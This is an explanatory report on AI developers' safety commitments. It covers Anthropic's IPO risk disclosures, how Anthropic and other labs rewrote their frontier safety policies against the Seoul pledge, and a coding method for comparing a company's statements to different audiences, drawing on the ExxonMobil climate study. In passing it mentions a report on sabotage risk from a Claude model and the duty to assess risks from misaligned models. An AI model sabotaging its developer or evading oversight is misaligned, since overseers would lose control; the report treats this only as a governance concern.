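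Alphabet and Microsoft have a reasonable defence. They earn most of their money from advertising and software, and a risk factor is supposed to cover what could harm this particular investment. A disaster that ended civilisation would harm every investment equally, so warning about it wouldn't help a buyer choose between Alphabet and a supermarket chain. The defence is weaker for smaller disasters. If a company's model helped someone carry out a biological attack, its shareholders would lose far more than the supermarket's.

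OpenAI was preparing to sell shares as well. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms Cooley and Wachtell in September as working on its offering. In the operating agreement of its former profit-making arm, OpenAI had already warned investors that its mission took precedence over profit. It advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) arrived.

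OpenAI published this warning on its website, so the public and investors read the same words. In October 2025 it reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. A company can't easily ask stock market investors to think of their purchase as a gift, so OpenAI's prospectus will show how much of the warning it has kept.

### Is the filing blunt or toned down?

Mills describes Anthropic's filing as "unusually candid". The State of AI, a website, explains why a risk factor may deserve more weight than an essay. Public warnings about extinction had done Anthropic little harm and helped it stand out as the careful company, but it can be liable for what it tells potential investors.

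Mowshowitz argues almost the opposite, that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice.

Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they compare the filing with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, and by that standard Anthropic was very frank. Mowshowitz compares it with the danger as he sees it and with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

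The form of the document explains much of what he noticed. Risk factors rarely give probabilities, and lawyers prefer "could" to "will". Anthropic sounded quite different in the video it made to promote the sale. Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles", though he also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The document and the video addressed the same investors, so the difference in tone must have come from their different purposes.

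But Mowshowitz is right that the form doesn't explain why Anthropic presents the benefits of AI as its own beliefs but not the risk of extinction. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes "we believe" when it describes benefits, as in its prediction that AI will transform every sector of the economy, but writes that concerns about extinction "have been raised". Nothing in securities law prevents a company from writing "we believe" about a danger, and Amodei does so in his essays. Other companies file under the same rules and don't mention catastrophic risk, so the rules leave a company considerable freedom in how it treats the subject.

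The evidence on paying for safety is mixed. In the September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said it competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. The company didn't disclose how much it spent on safety. Earlier that month, it had told the public that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Disclosure rules can't explain why it left such a figure out of the draft, because a company may always tell investors more than the rules require. On the other hand, the Pentagon dispute gave investors a concrete example of the company losing business over a principle.

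The most important omission from Anthropic's prospectus may be the six-week delay to its next model, from November to January. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81 billion. Amodei's essay about the delay came out twelve days later. If Anthropic had already decided on the delay by the 18th, buyers had good reason to expect the prospectus to mention it, since the company had told them that new models drive its revenue. If it decided afterwards, it had nothing to disclose. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have objected to the delay.

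## What happens to an old pledge when a company rewrites its policy?

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, promised the British government thirty days of testing and wrote the same promise into its own safety policy. Two years later it cuts the period in its policy to ten days, but the government's website still lists thirty. The mismatch began as a change over time, but now readers of the policy and readers of the government's page will find different promises from the same company, both apparently in force.

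An old pledge can easily stay on a government's record after the company's policy no longer matches it, because the company controls its policy but not the record. The most important example is the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to stop work on a model if they can't make it safe enough.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The promise is in paragraph four of the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024. In extreme cases, the companies promise neither to build nor to release a model if no safeguards can hold its risks under set thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and should explain how it set them.

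The two host governments announced the pledge, but it had other audiences too. The text gives a role to the US government, as the home government of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The public also heard that companies had promised to stop their models in some cases. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international report on AI safety, welcoming "companies' commitments to halt their models".

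The same paragraph also requires companies to publish the processes they intend to follow when a model reaches a threshold, including processes for continuing "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below" it. A company can break this promise by rewriting its policy, even if it has no model dangerous enough to trigger its promise to stop.

Two other passages give companies some freedom. A company's approach to the commitments "may evolve" if the company publishes its reasons, and it may define thresholds using capabilities, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors".

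### How Anthropic's policy changed

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged that if a model gained a particular dangerous ability, the company would pause development and release until it had a matching set of safeguards. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

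Anthropic's policy always included an exception, which became broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

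That was five months after Seoul, so Anthropic's policy had begun to diverge from the Seoul text well before the 2026 rewrite that attracted most of the criticism. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors were careless. It now starts with more modest safeguards and adds stricter ones if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

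Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it no longer obliges itself to meet a future security standard meant to stop governments from stealing its models, and instead lists that standard among its recommendations for everyone.

Anthropic also dropped a duty that might soon have applied. Under the old policy, once AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this point, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks convenient, though Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before the policy required one.

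Four smaller revisions followed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It also redefined the threshold for automated research twice, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December, so the 14-day wait that Amodei promised in an essay two days earlier is not yet part of the policy. Amodei wrote that the company hoped to formalise such steps over time.

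### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and although Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

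The other reasons were political and practical. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said that defining its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat the purpose of the policy.

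Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to accept it. They compare three options for Anthropic if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception to carry on, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when that wasn't true. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because "it's better to be honest about real-world constraints" than to keep a commitment that the company won't follow.

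This is a good argument for changing a promise that a company already expects to break, but a weaker argument that Anthropic had to make this particular change. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other promises it could have kept on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

They also think the old promise mattered even if Anthropic was never likely to pause, because releasing an inadequately protected model would have visibly broken it and caused a scandal, perhaps followed by regulation. A report that admits the risk is too high and explains why the company is going ahead probably won't cause the same reaction. Their other main worry is that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it.

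*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published around the time of the company's share sale in November 2026 by a coalition including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, since Anthropic announced it, explained it at length and kept the old versions online. The word is fairer to the rewrite's effect on the Seoul pledge, which the announcement doesn't mention.

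### When Anthropic would still stop

An appendix to the current policy describes how Anthropic would respond to its competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
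| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to stop if it has a dangerous model and a less careful competitor is close behind. It says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in that situation, which is the one where stopping would set it back most.

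This became a practical question on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications". If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, the first row of the table may apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI and Google are so close. The policy also requires an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic published its last risk report in August and, on its promised schedule, should publish the next by February 2027.

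A model can meet this threshold without posing an intolerable risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although those models may already have crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, while the Seoul promise to stop applies only if the risk itself becomes intolerable.

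Anthropic has delayed models several times when no promise required it to, including a six-week delay to its next model's training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

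These delays support the view that a company can still pause after dropping its promise to do so. But Anthropic chose how long they lasted, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive, not a response to an incident. The delays don't show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its lead for a year.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

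At least one other company made its safeguards depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, found that four companies had weakened commitments of this kind.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, rated models by the risk that remained after safeguards. The company would release only models rated medium or below, and would continue developing only those rated high or below. Under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI instead rated a model's capabilities and assessed whether the safeguards were sufficient for them. It still said that it would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed.

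The revision also added a clause under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

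Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul pledge. In it, Google said that if a model was nearing a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would put the model on hold or take other steps to keep it from reaching that capability without them. Under the February 2025 revision, Google's response "may" involve a hold. Google also wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone adopts them. It said its own use of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's.

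Meta published its first framework in February 2025 too, so it had no earlier one to weaken. It promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, and not to release one that posed a high risk. But a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's wouldn't meet that definition, so Meta didn't need a separate clause about competitors.

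### Do the rewrites break the Seoul pledge?

Whether a model stays within a company's risk limit depends on how the company defines the model's risk. Suppose Alder won't accept a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping to cause a catastrophe. Considered alone, its new model has a 4 in 1,000 chance. But a rival has already released a similar model that the same attackers could use, so Alder's release would raise the world's risk only from 4 in 1,000 to 4.5 in 1,000.

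Alder must stop if it counts all the risk from its model, but it can go ahead if it counts only the risk that its model adds, 0.5 in 1,000. Once it does, its rival can make the same calculation and conclude that withdrawing its own model would achieve almost nothing. Both companies then stay within their limits while the world faces more than four times the risk that either said it would tolerate.

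A company that wants to count only the added risk can cite the Seoul text in its defense. Companies set their own thresholds, and "other relevant risk factors" could reasonably include what competitors have released. The halt clause is also in a paragraph listed among the approaches that may evolve. Anthropic published its reasons for changing, as the text requires. If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the people the pledge was meant to protect might be worse off.

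The case against is that the text refers to risks "posed by a model or system", which most naturally means the risks of that model, even if other companies have similar ones. It allows approaches to evolve, but as ways of meeting stated outcomes, one of which is that companies effectively manage their risks. If a company could abandon the halt clause just by explaining why, the companies would have promised very little, and hardly what Bengio and the public understood them to promise. The companies also knew in May 2024 that they faced pressure from rivals, and they made no exception for it in the clause.

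The objection seems stronger on the wording, although the phrase about risk factors leaves real doubt. Even if it is right, none of the four companies has clearly broken the pledge's promise to stop, because nobody has shown that any of them continued with a model whose risks it had itself judged intolerable.

The companies differ in how well they have kept their promise to publish a process. OpenAI and Meta kept a stated point at which they would halt, and OpenAI's competitor clause would conflict with the Seoul commitments only if OpenAI used it to exceed its limits. Google's use of "may" is harder to reconcile with the "explicit processes" it promised, because readers can't tell from it when Google would stop.

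Judged by its written policy, Anthropic comes closest to breaking its pledge. The policy no longer names a level of risk at which the company would stop regardless of what its competitors did, and it includes a procedure for going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on its own models adding little to that risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. This process is more open than what most companies offer, but it doesn't require the risk to stay below a threshold for Anthropic to continue.

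Anthropic could settle the question by stating which parts of the Seoul text it still accepts, instead of only listing the text on its commitments page. That would give the governments that announced the original promise the same candour that Williams and Freund praise in the rewrite.

### The 2023 White House commitments

A pledge can also outlast the government that received it. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. Revoking the order didn't cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises and not part of it. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

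Anthropic gave the clearest answer about whether it still considered itself bound by the commitments. In early 2025 it removed a passage about them from its website, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed. After TechCrunch reported the removal in March, Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Without the watchdog, a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic had withdrawn from the commitments.

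The other six signatories (Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) don't seem to have renewed the promise as plainly, but that doesn't release them from it. They would have a better argument that parts of it have expired, because California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now cover some of the same issues, including public reporting on severe risks. But the companies made the promise to the federal government, which probably had federal rules in mind, and Congress still hasn't passed any that cover most of what they promised.

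## How can statements to different audiences be compared systematically?

The Midas Project was monitoring Anthropic's website, so it noticed that the company had removed its passage on the White House commitments. Differences between what a company tells different audiences are harder to spot. The documents are scattered across registers, filings and archives, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a pair of statements conflicts. A critic looking for conflicts will usually find some if the company has said enough.

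A fixed procedure lets someone else repeat the comparison and find exactly where they disagree with it. The procedure has seven steps: collect documents by audience, archive and date them, split them into individual claims, record the same fields for each claim, match related claims, classify each pair, and ask the company for its explanation. This section uses what Anthropic has told four audiences about outside evaluation of its models as an example.

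### Collecting documents by audience

A researcher should choose the company, the subject and the period before reading any of the statements, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick whichever subject makes the company look worst. The researcher should then look for everything the company told each audience on that subject during that period.

| Audience | Where to look | What is usually missing |
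|---|---|---|
| EU officials | Lobbying register and published lists of meetings | What the company asked for |
| US Congress and agencies | Quarterly lobbying reports, which name bills and spending | Whether the company supported or opposed a bill |
| Officials in general | Records requests | Blacked-out passages; the US federal law on records doesn't cover Congress |
| Agencies drafting rules | Responses to consultations | Anything the officials didn't ask about |
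| Legislators | Hearings and written follow-up answers | Private meetings and draft wording |
| Investors | Securities filings | Most companies that haven't sold shares to the public |
| The public | Company websites and archived copies | Versions that no archive saved |

Lobbying registers are the most disappointing of these sources. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) notes that registers and voluntary disclosures often leave it unclear whether a company supported or obstructed a policy. Researchers can use a register to identify which meetings to ask about, but they need another source to find out what the company requested.

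What companies tell officials privately often becomes public by luck. OpenAI's White Paper on the AI Act came out through a records request, and Anthropic's draft bill through a leak. Other developers may have sent officials similar papers that remain private, which would make those developers look more consistent. A fair ranking of companies should therefore use only the kinds of document available for all of them, and treat papers like these two separately.

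### Archiving and dating

Researchers should save a copy of every page and record when the company published it and when it took effect. The date printed on a page isn't always enough. An early archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page gives 19 November 2024 as the date of its last update, but it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so at least part of the text must be later than the printed date.

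Comparing that copy with Anthropic's version of 28 August 2025 shows how the company's account of outside evaluation changed.

| Subject | Early version | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | "We work with independent organizations" | "We have worked with a variety of independent organizations" |
| Money for outside evaluations | Has launched an initiative to fund them | "may fund third-party evaluations" |
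| Models that reach a dangerous capability | Would pose "intolerable levels of risk" under current safeguards | Need stronger security and deployment measures |
| Staff who have safety concerns | No description | Three ways to report them, one anonymous |

The rest of the page doesn't support reading the first two changes as a retreat. In other passages of both versions, Anthropic says in the present tense that it collaborates with the British and American government institutes "for independent testing", and that it is launching an initiative to fund evaluations. A researcher who read only the altered lines would record a weakening, because one change turns a present practice into a past one and the other turns a definite initiative into a possible one.

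The third change is worth asking the company about. The Seoul text uses "intolerable" for risks beyond a company's limit, so the early version tied Anthropic's thresholds to that promise. The sentence was gone by August 2025, six months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, though Anthropic may have removed it only to shorten the page.

A full comparison also turns up drift on other subjects. In the early version, Anthropic said that by default it didn't train its models on what users typed or received. By July 2026, it said instead that customers could opt out of training.

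### Splitting and coding

A claim should be small enough for the company to keep it or break it on its own. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at Seoul contains at least three claims about outside evaluation, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- Companies commit to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Their risk assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
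- They will explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks.

A company could satisfy the last of these three claims by explaining that it involves nobody outside the company. Giving the whole document a single code for outside evaluation would mean ignoring two of the claims.

The researcher then records each claim in eight fields: actor, action, object, condition, strength, place, period and audience. The table shows these fields for the claim closest to outside testing in each of four documents, with the audiences as column headings.

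| Field | British and South Korean governments | US president | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Seoul text, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 | Commitments page, July 2026 |
| Actor | Anthropic, as a signatory | Anthropic, as a signatory | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Action | Have outsiders attack its models | Have an outsider assess its controls | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Has had outsiders test its models |
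| Object | Frontier models, for severe and new threats | Internal safety controls | Access for evaluators | Its models |
| Condition | None | None reported | None; applies whatever rivals do | None |
| Strength | Promise | Promise | Promise | Description |
| Place | No limit | No limit reported | No limit reported | No limit |
| Period | From May 2024, no end date | From September 2026, no deadline | From autumn 2026 | The past, up to July 2026 |

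The entries for the president and investors are based on published accounts of the accord and the prospectus, including Mowshowitz's. A coder should check them against the original wording before treating them as final, because a single "may" or "aim to" would change the strength code.

The actor field excludes some statements that seem relevant. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress also dealt with outside evaluators, but the actor would be "all large developers", and the bill sets out what the law should require of them, so it belongs on a separate sheet with the company's other policy positions.

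### Matching and classifying

Matching statements by keyword will miss some of the most serious conflicts. For example, Alder's thirty-day promise to British testers and its announcement to investors of a Monday sale have almost no words in common. It is safer to match any two claims where keeping one could affect the company's ability to keep the other.

For each matched pair, the researcher asks four questions in order and stops at the first that gives a classification.

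1. Were both statements in force at the same time? If not, the difference is drift.
2. Can both be true, or can the company keep both? If not, they contradict each other.
3. Do they cover the same risks, models and places? If not, they differ in scope.
4. Does one bind the company more tightly? If so, they differ in strength.

The coder has to ask whether two statements contradict each other before asking whether they differ in scope. Otherwise the coder would classify Alder's two statements as differing in scope, since one is about testing and the other is about a sale date.

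The four claims form six pairs, and none is a contradiction, because Anthropic could keep all its promises at once by letting outsiders attack its frontier models, giving evaluators an employee's access and having an auditor assess its controls. Five pairs differ in scope, because attacking a model, assessing a company's controls and having access to its work are different things. The sixth pair, the Seoul text and the public page, differs in strength, because Anthropic promised the two governments that outsiders would test its models but on the page describes having arranged such tests.

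Even that difference is smaller than it looks. The Seoul text is public, and Anthropic's page names it as one of the pledges that its testing serves, so anyone who reads both knows about the promise. Similarly, Anthropic told both investors and the public about giving evaluators an employee's access, but the public announcement was in Amodei's September essay, so someone who compared only the prospectus with the page might conclude that only investors had been told. A researcher needs to check everything an audience could read before recording that it heard less.

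### Asking the company

The last step is to send the company both statements, with their dates and the proposed classification, and to publish its answer beside the result. In this example, the questions for Anthropic are whether outsiders will red-team every new frontier model or only some, and whether "have worked with" describes a practice it plans to continue.

Anthropic has already given part of an answer. It introduces the page as an account of how it is meeting its commitments, which would explain the past tense, and it encourages readers to consult the full documents for their scope. This explanation is reasonable, but it shouldn't change the classification, because the classification describes the wording. If Anthropic replied that it now has only some of its models tested, the researcher would learn something about its conduct, which should be judged with a separate rubric for kept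 promises.

### Do two coders agree?

Two people should code the same material without seeing each other's answers. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders sort 100 pairs of Alder's statements into contradictions and everything else.

| | Coder B: contradiction | Coder B: other | Total |
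|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: contradiction | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A: other | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 84 = 90 pairs, which sounds impressive. But coder A answers "contradiction" 10% of the time and coder B 12%. If they had given those answers at random, they would still have agreed on a proportion of 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, or about 80 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

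κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers commonly want about 0.8 before they rely on the codes. The two coders here fall well short because they agreed on only 6 of the 16 pairs in which at least one of them saw a contradiction. Coder A would report 10 contradictions by Alder and coder B would report 12, so their totals are close even though they often marked different pairs.

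When coders disagree too often, they usually discuss the disagreements, clarify the written instructions and code a new sample. High agreement, as measured by kappa, doesn't show that the coders are right, because two people who misunderstand a legal term in the same way will still agree.

### How sampling can create an inconsistency

Suppose Alder makes 40 statements about testing to regulators and 40 to investors, and 30 in each set are firm and 10 are vague. Alder is equally firm with both audiences, but someone who picks one statement at random from each set will get one firm and one vague statement 37.5% of the time (2 × ¾ × ¼). If they instead pick the firmest statement to regulators and the vaguest to investors, they will find a difference every time.

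Researchers can code all the statements, or a large random sample of them, and compare what proportion of the statements to each audience falls into each category. If most of the surviving regulatory documents are old, a change over time in what a company says can still look like a difference between audiences, even when every document is coded.

### The ExxonMobil study

The closest precedent for such a comparison comes from the oil industry. Journalists had accused ExxonMobil of casting doubt in public on climate science that it accepted in private. The company released documents in its defence and told people to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes (2017) analysed those documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

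They collected 187 documents of four kinds, including 36 New York Times "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces. One of the two coded every document for whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. Both then independently coded 36 randomly chosen documents to test their agreement. They also coded whether each document treated warming as serious and whether it doubted that anyone could solve the problem.

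| Kind of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Of those, acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public but took no view on whether it had broken the law, which New York later asked a court to decide.

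The figure for internal papers depends heavily on which doubts count as reasonable. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it as reasonable until 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. Nearly all the internal papers are older than that. If all doubt is counted, the share that acknowledged human-caused warming without doubting it falls from 80% to 17%, while 61% both acknowledged and doubted it.

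The allowance is sensible, since a scientist who was unsure in 1982 wasn't misleading anyone. But it means comparing the internal papers with the advertorials, which ran from 1989 to 2004, is partly comparing two periods. The research papers are better evidence because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials, when the company's scientists were acknowledging in journals what its advertisements called uncertain.

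The study also shows why a percentage of agreement isn't enough. The coders judged each document's position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and on whether it was serious. They agreed on 89% of documents for each question, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.85 for the first and 0.77 for the second. This is probably because 63% of the documents took no position on seriousness, compared with 32% on the first question, which made chance agreement more likely.

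ExxonMobil published its criticism in the same journal. In *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Swarup (2020), a vice president of the company, objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. Before the merger, the advertorials were Mobil's and the internal papers were mostly Exxon's. The actor field therefore differed, so a disagreement between those documents does not show that one company told two audiences different things.

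In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so the relevant set was bound to be small. They had labelled each advertorial with the company that placed it, and argued that the merged company inherited responsibility for both predecessors. They had also found a 1983 report in which Mobil described estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C.

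The 1983 report is a better answer because it bears on what Mobil knew when it bought the advertisements. The argument about inherited responsibility settles only who should take the blame. The merged company also kept placing doubtful advertorials after 1999, when Exxon and Mobil were no longer separate companies.

The criticism of the sampling was partly right. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched much more widely and examined 1,448 advertorials. For 1989 to 2004, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first sample. Across all the years covered, the share was 51%. The first sample had exaggerated the doubt, but the gap between the advertorials and the research papers remained large.

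Critics could also object to the funding on both sides. Swarup cited a review by a content analysis specialist whom ExxonMobil had paid, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had supported the original study. The funding doesn't show who was right, but Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind their codes, so anyone who doubts the coding can redo it.

A study of AI companies could copy most of this design, but it would have to add investors, since Supran and Oreskes left out shareholder reports. It would also have far fewer internal papers, because ExxonMobil's became available decades after its staff wrote them.

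### Automating the comparison

Coding by hand is slow, and researchers have been trying to automate it for several years. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used algorithms to compare the vocabulary of 180 of the company's documents, and found that the company overemphasised some terms in public and avoided others. Word counts can show that a company talks about different things to different people, but not that two of its statements conflict.

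Detecting conflict requires software that can identify the position a text takes. The think tank InfluenceMap runs LobbyMap, a platform on which analysts score companies' positions on climate policy from +2 (strongly supporting) to −2 (opposing). They draw on seven kinds of source, including financial disclosures, social media and direct consultation with governments, so the result is close to a record of each company's positions by audience. *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Morio and Manning, 2023) turned more than 10,000 of these documents into a test for language models.

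The best model tested had an F-score of 57.3% on identifying the positions in a document. An F-score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. When the model also had to identify exactly the right pages, the score fell to 31.5%. It often labelled a company as supporting a policy when the analysts had recorded no position or a mixed one. In a comparison between audiences, that error would make a vague statement look firm and could create a false difference in strength between statements.

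Kolli and colleagues tried newer language models on the same kind of task in 2025. Given the passages that the human analysts relied on, their system matched the analysts' exact score 34.5% of the time and came within one step, on the same side of neutral, 67.3% of the time. Both rates were only slightly lower when the system had to find the passages itself, so most of the errors came from judging the text rather than finding it. The test used a small model, and the best models of late 2026, which are much stronger, would probably do better.

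Two studies from 2026 look directly for contradictions, but only within individual privacy policies. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older, specialised software on ten policies. One of the older tools reported five contradictions, all in the retailer Shein's policy, and all five were false alarms. The language models found substantially more contradictions than the older tools.

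The models missed more when they had to extract facts. Compared with experts' labels on a standard set of policies, they found about 71% of the passages on what a company collects and on what it shares with others. Of the passages they picked out, 82% of those on collection and 91% of those on sharing were correct. A contradiction involves two claims, so a model that finds each with a probability of 0.71 will find both only about half the time, if its misses are independent.

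*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) describes a system similar to the procedure above. Three language models split each policy into single statements and record details such as their subject and scope. Filters then pair promises with descriptions of practices that might contradict them, and three models vote on whether each pair conflicts. The system found at least one contradiction in the 2026 policies of 12.2% of 123 companies, and in the 2015 policies of 36.5% of 115 companies. The two runs used different filters, so the figures don't show that policies improved.

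Nobody has checked the votes against human experts' judgments, so the error rate is unknown. Brackin describes the figures as lower bounds because the filters discard so many pairs, but this is true only if most of the contradictions the models confirmed are real. The figures also depend on the models and filters used. When Brackin repeated the work with different models and removed one of the filters, the figure for the 2026 policies rose to 20.3%.

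The system also uses a looser definition of contradiction than this comparison does. It counts a promise not to sell personal data as contradicted if the same policy describes giving data to advertising partners, though the two statements could both be literally true, depending on what "sell" means. In a 2022 case against the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general treated sharing data with advertising partners as selling it under state law. Neither a model nor a person can classify the pair correctly without the legal definition.

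When contradictions are rare, most of the pairs that even a good detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 pairs of Alder's statements include 10 real contradictions, and a model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless pairs. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged pairs, or 15%, are real contradictions. The model still saves a lot of work, because a person can check 59 pairs in a day or two, but publishing its list unchecked would mean making about 50 false accusations against Alder.

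A further difficulty in studying AI companies is that the best tools for the job come from those same companies. Someone who asks Claude to judge Anthropic's statements, or GPT to judge OpenAI's, can't easily rule out bias. Brackin repeated the privacy study using models from three Chinese developers as judges, and none of those developers had a policy in either collection. Researchers studying frontier developers would struggle to find capable models from companies with no stake in the result, but they could use models from several rivals and report where a model's judgment of its own maker differs from the other models' judgments.

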